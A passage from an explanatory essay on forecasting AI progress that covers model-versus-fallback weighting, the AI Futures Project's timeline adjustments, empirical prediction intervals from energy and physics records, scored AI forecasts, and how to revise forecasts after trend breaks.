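Even an opinion formed without the model only approximates the right fallback, because learning that the model is wrong is also information. If models of this kind usually err towards early dates, the fallback probability for an early date should be lower than the forecaster's original figure. Considering each type of failure separately can help, because a critic can then dispute each part of the estimate. Suppose the 20% chance of error consists of a 5% chance of a bug, a 10% chance of a bad structure and a 5% chance of a mistaken theory, with fallbacks of 85%, 60% and 35% respectively. The weighted average of these fallbacks is 60%, as in the first example.

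### Whether this creates probabilities from nothing

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to a similar argument, which he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit" (*Epistemics (Part 10)*, 2025). Someone who lacks good evidence for a surprising claim gives it a modest probability, such as 1%, and then argues that the stakes are so high that 1% is enough. He is criticizing people who give great weight to the far future, and who often assume that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay low. The essay does not discuss Ord and colleagues, but the same objection can be made to the 1% fallback in the disaster example, since nobody measured it.

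Thorstad points out that people can invent such claims without limit. For example, one could suppose that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. Most of these scenarios exclude each other, so nearly all of them must have tiny probabilities, and Thorstad would readily put the carol scenario below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A conclusion that depends on several such claims is also much less likely than any one of them. If it depends on three independent claims with a 1% chance each, its chance is only one in a million.

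Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticised, replied that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works, and that the carols are far less credible than the claim in dispute. The reply is fair, but both still agree that the number needs an argument.

Part of the objection has a good answer. The fallback probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 100%, so a forecaster cannot give 1% to every frightening story. Ord and colleagues also considered whether their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is safe. They replied that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to cause disaster than holding on to it. Physicists had at least described ways in which a collider could cause one. A forecaster can also use records of past errors to estimate the chance that an argument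 is wrong, rather than inventing a number.

Those records don't supply the fallback, though, because a retraction rate measures how often papers fail, not how often disasters follow. Ord and colleagues tried to defend their conclusion by applying their method to their own reasoning. In one example, they raise a report's risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. They noted that even if their reasoning has a 90% chance of being wrong, the risk is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. But this calculation assumes the one in a million, which already includes a fallback they chose for illustration, so someone who rejects that fallback has no reason to accept the result.

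The objection is weaker for most AI forecasts, where the probabilities are not tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about the risk of disaster from AI, but accepts that such probabilities often have to come from the contested judgement of experts. The objection still applies in the tails of a distribution. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance to AI progress stopping permanently next year, only because "the model could be wrong", should be able to explain how progress could stop or point to a record of similar cases.

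### How the AI Futures Project adjusted its models

The AI Futures Project publishes its models' outputs alongside the dates its forecasters believe, so readers can see how much the forecasters allow for model error. In April 2025, Lifland's two models of when a superhuman coder would arrive had medians in 2027 and December 2028, while Lifland's overall median was 2030. Jurkovic's models both gave 2027, and Jurkovic chose 2028. Three professional forecasters adjusted their forecast from 2032 to 2033. All of these adjustments were towards later dates.

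The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Lifland's reasons: the model might be muddled, rest on a poor framework or lack important factors, and other methods seemed to point to later dates. In the formula, the possible faults lower P(A), and the other methods supply the fallback.

One of the models already allowed for unknown obstacles. It added up the time needed to close a series of gaps between existing AI systems and a superhuman coder, and the last gap stood for "unknown unknowns". Lifland gave this last gap a median of 5.5 months and an 80% interval from 1 to 30 months. Because the time needed to close a gap is always positive, including it could only delay the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder.

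In May 2025, after criticism, Lifland corrected the two models, and their medians moved to 2029 and 2030. By making the adjustment, Lifland had therefore already allowed for the effect of errors not yet found. The method had worked, and Lifland used it again on the new model in December.

| Forecast | Model's output | Lifland's overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, April 2025, median | December 2028 | 2030 |
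| Automated Coder, December 2025, median | Late 2030 | Mid 2032 |
| Automated Coder, December 2025, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |

The AI Futures Project reports that the main reasons in December were unknown errors and the possibility that a shortage of training data would slow progress. Lifland allowed less for unknown errors than in April because the team had tested the new model much better.

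For the period after Automated Coder, Lifland adjusted the forecast in the opposite direction, raising the model's 43% chance of superintelligence within three years to 60%. Lifland thought unknown errors were a reason to expect slower progress at this stage too, but gave more weight to the model's known omissions. It left out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy, all of which would speed up progress.

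Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides, leaving a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no human-level AI in 2050. Caution was a reason to forecast later dates, but Kokotajlo's private information and intuition that Automated Coder was less than five years away were reasons to forecast earlier ones.

### Shifting and widening

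Applying the formula to each date shows how the two adjustments differ. In this invented example, the forecaster gives the model 80% weight, and each of the last three rows uses a different fallback for the other 20%.

| Forecast | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Combined with a wide fallback (20%, 50%, 70%) | 12% | 50% | 86% |
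| Combined with a late fallback (5%, 20%, 60%) | 9% | 44% | 84% |
| Combined with an early fallback (40%, 75%, 90%) | 16% | 55% | 90% |

The wide fallback leaves the median at the end of 2030 and adds probability on both sides, as Kokotajlo did. The late fallback moves the median to about mid 2032 if the probability rises evenly after 2030, which is about as far as Lifland moved it. To justify that shift with this much trust in the model, the forecaster has to believe that the milestone has only a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 if the model is wrong. The possibility of unknown errors does not support such a strong claim about the world.

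The choice between widening and shifting matters most to people who have to prepare for an early arrival. Widening raises the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from 10% to 12%, while shifting lowers it to 9%, so the same doubt about the model can make preparation seem more or less urgent.

Readers usually can't tell which fallback a forecaster had in mind. Lifland and colleagues report that in August 2026 Halstead thought the model's probabilities for Automated Coder were too confident. Halstead reduced the probability for January 2030 from 70% to 60% and the probability for January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. If Halstead's trust in the model was 80%, these cuts imply fallbacks of about 20% and 40%. If it was 50%, the fallbacks were about 50% and 70%. When a forecaster publishes both the trust and the fallback, critics can see which one they disagree with.

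### Whether unknown causes mean delay

Halstead wrote that unknown unknowns "should shift the median later", and Lifland made the same assumption in all three forecasts. The corrections to the AI 2027 model and the pace of progress in 2025 both supported this assumption. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to 75%.

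In 2026, by contrast, AI mostly progressed faster than forecasters expected. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought this was much too conservative. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's median for Automated Coder had moved to mid-2030, slightly earlier than the model's unadjusted date from December. Todd found that over 18 months, only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. The largest surprise came in November, when METR estimated how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Lifland and colleagues, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions from August had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large.

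Obstacles may still appear. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based forecasts of task length with internal figures from OpenAI and Google for their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's finding is evidence about automating AI research but not about the later step to superintelligence, which may depend on data from outside AI. Unknown causes could therefore bring one milestone forward and delay the next.

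These surprises are too few and too closely related to show that unknown causes usually speed AI up, but they are enough to reject the automatic assumption that unknown causes delay it. The search for errors may also be biased. Ord and colleagues warn that people who want a particular answer tend to build models that produce it. People who find an early date absurd may likewise look harder for mistakes that made the date too early.

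A better argument for a long late tail is that a milestone expected in four years can arrive at most four years early but could be decades late. This can justify moving the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, but not moving the median.

A model's structure can also suggest whether its omissions make the forecast too early or too late. If a model requires several steps in a row, a forgotten step adds time. Three steps of six months take 18 months, and a fourth makes it 24. But a forgotten route to the same goal shortens the expected wait. Suppose the known route is equally likely to take 18 or 30 months, for an average of 24, and a second, independent route has the same odds. At least one of them takes 18 months in three cases out of four, so the average wait falls to 21 months. The AI 2027 model included an "unknown unknowns" gap to allow for forgotten steps, but no entry for forgotten routes.

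## Setting the width of a forecast from past errors

The AI Futures Project's forecasters used judgement to decide how far to shift or widen their models' output. A forecaster can also measure how far similar past forecasts missed and set the width of the new forecast to match. Earlier forecasters left out causes too, which added to their errors, so this method makes some allowance for missing causes without anyone having to name them.

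### The procedure

An empirical prediction interval is a range calculated from past errors. The forecaster collects old forecasts of the same kind of quantity over the same horizon and divides each outcome by its forecast. The forecaster then multiplies the new forecast by the lowest and highest of these ratios to get the ends of the interval.

In an invented example, the ratios of outcome to forecast for ten past forecasts are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2, 2.9 and 4.0. Multiplying a new forecast of 100 by the lowest and highest ratios gives a range from 60 to 400.

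If the new forecast is like the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the eleven places when we rank all eleven by size. The outcome falls outside the range only if the new ratio comes first or last, which has a chance of 2/11. The range therefore covers the outcome with probability 9/11, or about 82%. With n past forecasts, the chance of an outcome outside everything seen so far is

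2 / (n + 1)

| Past forecasts | Chance that the next outcome falls outside all of them |
|---|---|
| 4 | 40% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 19 | 10% |
| 39 | 5% |
| 99 | 2% |

These figures assume ideal conditions. A 98% interval requires 99 comparable forecasts, and most questions about AI have fewer. The formula also puts no limit on the size of a miss, since ratios of 4.1 and 400 each count as one outcome outside the range.

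Some AI quantities need a different scale. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 60% can't be multiplied by 4. The forecaster can instead convert the score to odds, multiply the odds, and convert back. A score of 60% has odds of 1.5 (60/40), and multiplying by 4 gives odds of 6, or a score of about 86%.

For dates, the natural ratio is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait, but the record is biased toward early arrivals until all the forecasts have come due. Suppose a 2024 survey put one milestone in 2040 and another in 2050. Anyone checking it in 2026 could score only milestones that had arrived early, because the rest would still be pending, so every available ratio would be below 1 even if half of the milestones eventually arrived late.

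### Energy forecasts

Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested the method on the Annual Energy Outlook, which the US Energy Information Administration has published for more than 30 years. For 18 quantities, such as the price of natural gas and total electricity sales, they calculated intervals from the errors up to 2002 and checked them against the forecasts of 2003 to 2014.

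Each Outlook gives a reference forecast and several scenarios. On average, the range between the highest and lowest scenarios contained only 14% of the actual values. For every quantity, at least one of the empirical methods did better than the scenarios. The best general choice was a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on the forecast, with the standard deviation of the past errors as its width. It came first or second for 14 of the 18 quantities.

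Unlike the range from observed ratios, a normal curve extends beyond the largest error in the record. To fit one to the invented example, we take the logarithm of each ratio, so that doubling and halving count as equally large errors. The standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.594. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, which is a factor of exp(1.28 × 0.594), or 2.14. The 80% interval for the forecast of 100 is therefore 47 to 214.

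This range is lower than 60 to 400 because it is centred on the forecast, while the past outcomes were typically about 1.45 times their forecasts. Correcting for this by multiplying the forecast by 1.45 would move the range to 68 to 312. Kaack and colleagues found that such corrections usually made energy forecasts worse. The corrections helped only for coal production and residential energy use, where past bias predicted future bias well enough.

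The comparison is a little unfair to the Outlook, because its scenarios show what happens when an assumption changes, without assigning probabilities. Its reference forecast also assumes that laws stay as they are, much as the AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown. Laws did change, so the past errors include the effect of something the forecasters held fixed. This makes an interval calculated from those errors closer to a forecast of what will actually happen.

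The method works only if future errors resemble past ones, a condition that Kaack and colleagues call essential, citing Lee and Scholtes's *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* (2013). They doubt that the energy record meets it, because the agency kept revising its models while technology and rules changed. The intervals still outperformed the scenarios. AI changes faster than the energy industry, so an AI forecaster should treat 82% as an upper limit on the coverage of a range set this way.

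### How often stated ranges fail

A forecaster without a record of comparable errors can use one from another field. Physics has the longest record, because physicists state an uncertainty with nearly every measurement, and later measurements show whether it was large enough. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) describes Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the charge of the electron. The measurement was wrong by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because Millikan used a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

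Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often a new result differed from the old one by more than 2.3 times the old result's standard deviation. If the errors followed a normal curve, this would happen 2% of the time. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that the actual share ranged from about 10% to 40%.

Agreement between measurements is only weak evidence that they are accurate. Six measurements of a slight asymmetry in particle physics agreed reasonably well before 1973, but Henrion and Fischhoff report that later ones differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody had found a fault in the experiments that explained the gap.

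*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), a larger study, gives similar results. It took 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, compared them in pairs, and divided each difference by the pair's combined uncertainty.

| Measurements | Differ by more than 2 standard uncertainties | Differ by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
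| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Bailey gives an example of an unmodelled cause. For five years, physicists at the LEP collider near Geneva measured the mass of a particle called the Z boson without suspecting that local trains affected the result. Current leaking from the electric railway flowed through the vacuum pipe and changed the collider's magnetic field.

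*Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) explains why large misses are so common. Each stated standard deviation is too small by an unknown factor, and mixing normal curves of different widths produces a curve with much fatter tails. If half of all stated ranges are right and half are three times too narrow, the chance of a miss larger than two stated standard deviations is the average of 4.6% and 50%, or about 28%. The chance of a miss larger than five stated standard deviations is nearly 5%, instead of less than one in a million.

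Shlyakhter fitted curves of this kind to physical measurements, to United Nations population projections for 133 countries, and to American energy projections for 1990. The chance of a miss larger than two stated standard deviations was about 25% for the measurements and almost 50% for the population and energy projections. Compared with a normal curve, these curves make a 95% interval about twice as wide for measurements and about four times as wide for projections.

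Even these factors may be too small, because Shlyakhter dropped about a quarter of the energy projections, and 31 countries, because their errors were extreme. Shlyakhter also had to assume that the published high and low estimates marked a 68% range, since the forecasters gave no probability. If the forecasters intended a wider range, they were more overconfident than the curves indicate.

Energy projections for 1990 were generally more accurate when made in 1987 than in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so surprises relative to the stated range were about as common. AI forecasters who narrow their ranges as a date approaches could repeat this mistake.

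Overconfidence extends beyond scientists. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials and found them overwhelmingly overconfident. Weather forecasters are a well-known exception. Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute their good calibration to practice on many similar events and to quick feedback, both of which people who forecast AI years ahead lack.

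Shlyakhter proposes multiplying the stated range by a safety factor taken from records of past errors. The forecaster should calculate the ordinary range first and publish the factor separately, so that a reader who disagrees with the factor can remove it.

### The scored record of AI forecasts

AI now has a modest record of its own. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to what actually happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

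| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Their underestimates of AI therefore need a more specific explanation than general pessimism about technology.

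Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing changes, or extend the current trend. The median forecast did better than individuals, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favours simple rules.

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The Navier–Stokes solution came less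 than two years after the survey, compared with a median forecast of about 29 years.

People who followed AI more closely did only somewhat better. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of AI experts repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the yearly chance were constant over those 15 years, it would be about 6%. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

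Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that require a new idea. Benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, contain only problems with known answers. His error was about how capabilities relate to each other, and he could not have corrected it using a record of benchmark forecasts.

The next table applies the ratio method to forecasts scored by Todd and by Lifland and Kokotajlo. SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench Pro are tests of programming.

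| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (AI 2027) | 85% | 74.5% | 0.88 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (a forecasting survey) | 88% | 81% | 0.92 |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue in 2025 (AI 2027) | $18 billion | About $20 billion | 1.1 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% | 1.4 |
| Largest AI company's yearly revenue, September 2026 (AI 2027) | $38 billion | About $65 billion | 1.7 |
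| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | At least 2.3 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | At least 2.9 |

These seven ratios would turn a new forecast of 100 into a range from 88 to at least 290, but the nominal 75% coverage isn't credible because the forecasts come from different people, with horizons from a few months to about a year and a half. The scores should also be compared on the odds scale, where the FrontierMath ratio is about 33 instead of 2.9. The table does show that AI forecasts are commonly off by a factor of two or more, even when well-informed people are looking 18 months ahead.

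Revenue also beat most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion, may turn out too high.

AI 2027 is the main case of a forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. Its overall pace score was 65%, later 75%, but the results for individual measures varied widely. SWE-bench scores rose by 2.5 points by mid-2025, less than a fifth of the predicted 13. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted, while its revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

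Lifland and Kokotajlo used the overall score to correct the scenario's dates. AI 2027 appeared in April 2025 and placed the step from automated coding to superintelligence between about 21 and 32 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those waits become 32 and 49 months, which moves the step to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they become 28 and 43 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the dates later still because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

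Todd notes that AI 2027 described the single most likely path. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely date comes before the median, so progress should fall behind such a scenario more often than not. A low pace score therefore doesn't show that the underlying forecast was too fast.

### Bias and width

A forecaster can miss often because the forecasts lean one way or because the intervals are too narrow. Checking where the outcomes fell distinguishes these problems, but counting the misses doesn't. In this invented example, three forecasters each gave twenty 80% intervals.

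| Forecaster | Below the interval | Lower half | Upper half | Above the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Biased towards slow progress | 0 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Intervals too narrow | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

For each of the last two forecasters, 12 of 20 outcomes fell within the forecast intervals. The biased forecaster should move the whole interval up, because widening it equally on both sides would put too much probability on outcomes that rarely happen. The other forecaster should widen the interval without moving its centre.

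Past errors in forecasting AI benchmarks look mostly like bias towards underestimating progress. The tournament's participants underestimated AI on all four benchmark questions, and both of Todd's misses predicted slower progress than occurred. Grey and Segerie (2025) generalise in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect". AI 2027 and the SWE-bench forecasts are exceptions.

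The evidence that the intervals were too narrow is weaker. The outcome fell inside the interval for three of Todd's five formal forecasts. A forecaster with perfectly calibrated 80% intervals would get three or fewer out of five about 26% of the time, so this result could easily be luck.

Murphy and colleagues give a better reason to widen an individual's interval. In their panel, roughly half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the split is exactly even and an expert has no reason to trust their own view over their colleagues', the total variance is twice the expert's own. The expert should then multiply their standard deviation by √2, or about 1.4.

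The energy record is a reason not to correct the bias by doubling every AI forecast, because a correction helps only while the cause of the bias persists. Todd attributes many of the misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, which left the forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. On the curve that progress follows, a rise from 10% to 20% is as large a step as one from 2% to 4%.

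Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. A forecaster who now uses the faster trend and then doubles the result would count the same cause twice. It is better to centre the forecast on the best current trend and use the old errors to set its width. The range should extend further on the upper side if AI is speeding up its own development and the trend line doesn't already include that effect.

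### Why many misses can count as few

The four benchmark misses in the tournament share one cause, so they are not independent evidence. Language models improved faster than expected, which raised the scores on every test. Todd's misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro have the same cause.

If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then n errors carry as much information about the average bias as

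n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. This follows from the variance of an average, which is σ²/n for independent errors with variance σ², and σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n for correlated ones. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 10 / 5.5, or 1.8. A thousand such questions would still count as fewer than two. Someone who cites ten missed benchmarks as proof of a lasting bias may have evidence worth only two.

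Correlation among past errors also makes an empirical interval too narrow. In the extreme case, one shared surprise doubles ten outcomes relative to their forecasts, and nothing else varies. All ten ratios of outcome to forecast are then 2, so the interval has no width, although the next period could bring a very different surprise. In a milder case, half of the error variance comes from a surprise that all ten past forecasts shared, and the new forecast faces a new, independent one. If the errors follow a normal curve, the range of the ten past ratios then contains the new ratio about 60% of the time, instead of the 82% expected with independent errors.

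Forecasts from different periods are therefore more useful than extra questions from the same period. Ten benchmark forecasts made in 2025 mostly reflect that year's conditions, while one from each of ten different years would show how much the surprises vary. AI's modern record is too short for that, which is a good reason to use forecast errors from energy, population and other technologies, and to make the range wider than AI's own record suggests.

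### The dispute over yes/no questions

Forecasting tournaments consist largely of yes/no questions. Taleb and Tetlock described the limits of such questions in a 2013 paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*. A yes/no bet pays a fixed amount, so a bettor loses no more from an extreme outcome than from a mild one. Most real exposures have no such limit. For example, a company loses more from a large chip shortage than from a small one.

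Two forecasters can agree on the yes/no question and still expect very different losses. In an invented example, both give a 5% chance that a loss will exceed some threshold K. Each thinks that, once the loss has exceeded K, the chance that it also exceeds a larger amount x is (K/x)^α. The number α sets how quickly larger losses become rare. The average loss beyond the threshold is then

αK / (α − 1)

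for any α above 1. It comes to 1.5K if α is 3, and to 6K if α is 1.2. The two forecasters always receive the same score on the yes/no question, although one expects four times as much damage as the other when the threshold breaks.

Taleb went further in *On the statistical differences between binary forecasts and real-world payoffs* (2020), arguing that a good record on yes/no forecasts can even be misleading. Someone who gives every disaster a probability of zero will usually score very well. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, that person has an 82% chance of a perfect record after 20 years, but may have made no preparations for the disaster.

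In the joint paper, Taleb concedes that yes/no forecasts are mathematically tractable and largely immune to black swans. Tournaments can therefore measure real skill when the payoff is limited, as in a bet on who will win an election.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied to Taleb's later criticism in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022). They denied that their research claimed to map the extreme tails, and argued that society can improve its probability estimates and prepare for systemic risks at the same time. Tetlock had already conceded in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, that there was no evidence that anyone could predict anything beyond the obvious about politics or the economy ten years ahead. He and Gardner also argued that ordinary forecasting questions are useful after a shock. Few people foresaw the attacks of September 11, but afterwards a forecaster could estimate the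 chance that the United States would invade Afghanistan.

One way to bring the two sides closer is to ask about several thresholds. The forecasters in the example disagree sharply about losses above 10K, with one giving them a 0.005% chance and the other 0.3%. Asking about this threshold reveals the disagreement but hardly helps to settle it, because even if the higher figure is right, we would expect only one such loss in about 300 comparable, independent questions.

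*Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions. Collective forecasts generally matched the frequency of events across the 12 domains, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, so a good record didn't show whose view of extinction risk to trust. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises the same question about AI systems, which now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Nobody yet knows how quickly that success fades on other kinds of question.

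The Millennium Prize forecast shows that a forecast can score well and still be far off on timing. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The panel's 60% chance by 2040 scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, while a coin toss scores 0.25. But a mathematics department that had planned for a solution in the late 2030s would have been more than ten years late. Taleb is right about this use of scores, because the department's decision depended on how early the solution came.

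Scored forecasts are still the best evidence for the middle of a distribution, but the tails have to come from an assumption about its shape. That assumption greatly affects the estimated chance of extreme outcomes. In the invented example, where the forecast was 100, a normal curve gave a 10% chance of an outcome above 214 and only a 0.5% chance of one above 459. Bailey found that scientific errors follow curves with much fatter tails. A curve of that kind, adjusted to give the same 10% chance above 214, gives about a 3% chance above 459.

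## Revising a forecast after a surprise

One outcome in five should fall outside a well-calibrated 80% prediction interval. Such an outcome may be an ordinary miss or the first sign of a trend break, and the forecaster usually has to revise the forecast before knowing which.

### Three readings of one jump

Suppose an index of AI capability starts at 0, rises by 10 points a year for five years, and then rises by 16 in the sixth, to 66. Average growth over the six years is 11 points a year, so a forecaster who uses the average expects 77 next year, while one who uses only the latest change expects 82. Which forecast is more accurate depends on why the index jumped.

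| Why the index rose by 16 | Next year's value | Error of the six-year average | Error of the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth has risen to 16 a year and stays there | 82 | 5 | 0 |
| A one-off gain added 6 points, and the old growth resumes | 76 | 1 | 6 |
| A measurement error added 6 points to the last value | 70 | 7 | 12 |

Forecasting from the latest change does better than forecasting from the average only if the growth rate has changed. Ignoring measurement error, the two methods have the same expected error if the new rate has a 50% chance of lasting. The average also adapts very slowly. The index would have to grow by 16 points a year for 25 years before its average growth came within a point of 16.

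Until the cause is clear, the forecaster can keep each reading as a separate branch. After three years, the first two readings give 114 and 96, so averaging them into a single forecast of 105 would match neither. Todd did roughly this kind of averaging in early 2025.

The next observation then provides much of the evidence for choosing among the three readings. Suppose they start out equally likely, each prediction has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and next year's value is 81. The probability that growth has changed rises from 33% to 79%, and the probability of a one-off gain falls to 21%.

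### Why models keep missing after a shift

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry tried to explain in *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999) why detailed economic models often forecast worse than crude extrapolations. They argued that the main cause is a shift in the average level or growth rate around which a series moves. A change in how strongly one variable responds to another harms forecasts less if those averages stay the same.

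Many economic models assume that a series returns to a normal level. Suppose the normal level was 100, the series has moved permanently to 120, and the model assumes that half of any gap closes each period. The model then predicts 110 every period, which is 10 points too low, until someone updates its normal level. A forecaster who repeats the last value makes no error, even without knowing why the series moved.

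One remedy is to add the model's latest error to its next forecast, which here gives 110 + 10, or 120. This correction helps after a real shift, but it makes forecasts less accurate in quiet periods because it carries each period's noise into the next forecast. If the model's errors are independent from one period to the next, the correction doubles their variance. A run of errors in the same direction is therefore a better reason to use it than one large error.

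### Testing for a break

A forecaster who looks at a chart and picks the date where it seems to bend will too often find a break where there is none. Running 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

A common safeguard is to charge a penalty for each extra parameter. In its study of reasoning models, Epoch AI allowed one of its curves to bend only if the bend improved the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For a fitted curve with normal errors this is

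BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of parameters. A lower score is better. A bend adds two parameters, its date and the new slope. With 20 points, it lowers the score only if it cuts the squared errors by more than 26%.

A curve can pass this test and still predict badly, so Epoch AI repeated its tests on later data each time it added an observation. It also checked whether removing any single model would change which curve ranked first. These tests supported a break in 2024 but left its size uncertain. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% from October 2024, less than half the 90% acceleration in its own index.

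Some apparent breaks in a trend come from adding together things that grow at different rates. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total kept rising. For example, if one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has accelerated. The total can't grow more than tenfold a year unless one of the companies speeds up.

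Noise is the other common cause of surprises. METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 had such a wide uncertainty interval that METR's David Rein warned people to take the words "extremely noisy" literally, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

### METR's estimate of November 2026

All of these problems affect METR's November estimate for Anthropic. From August to October, a small METR team worked at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

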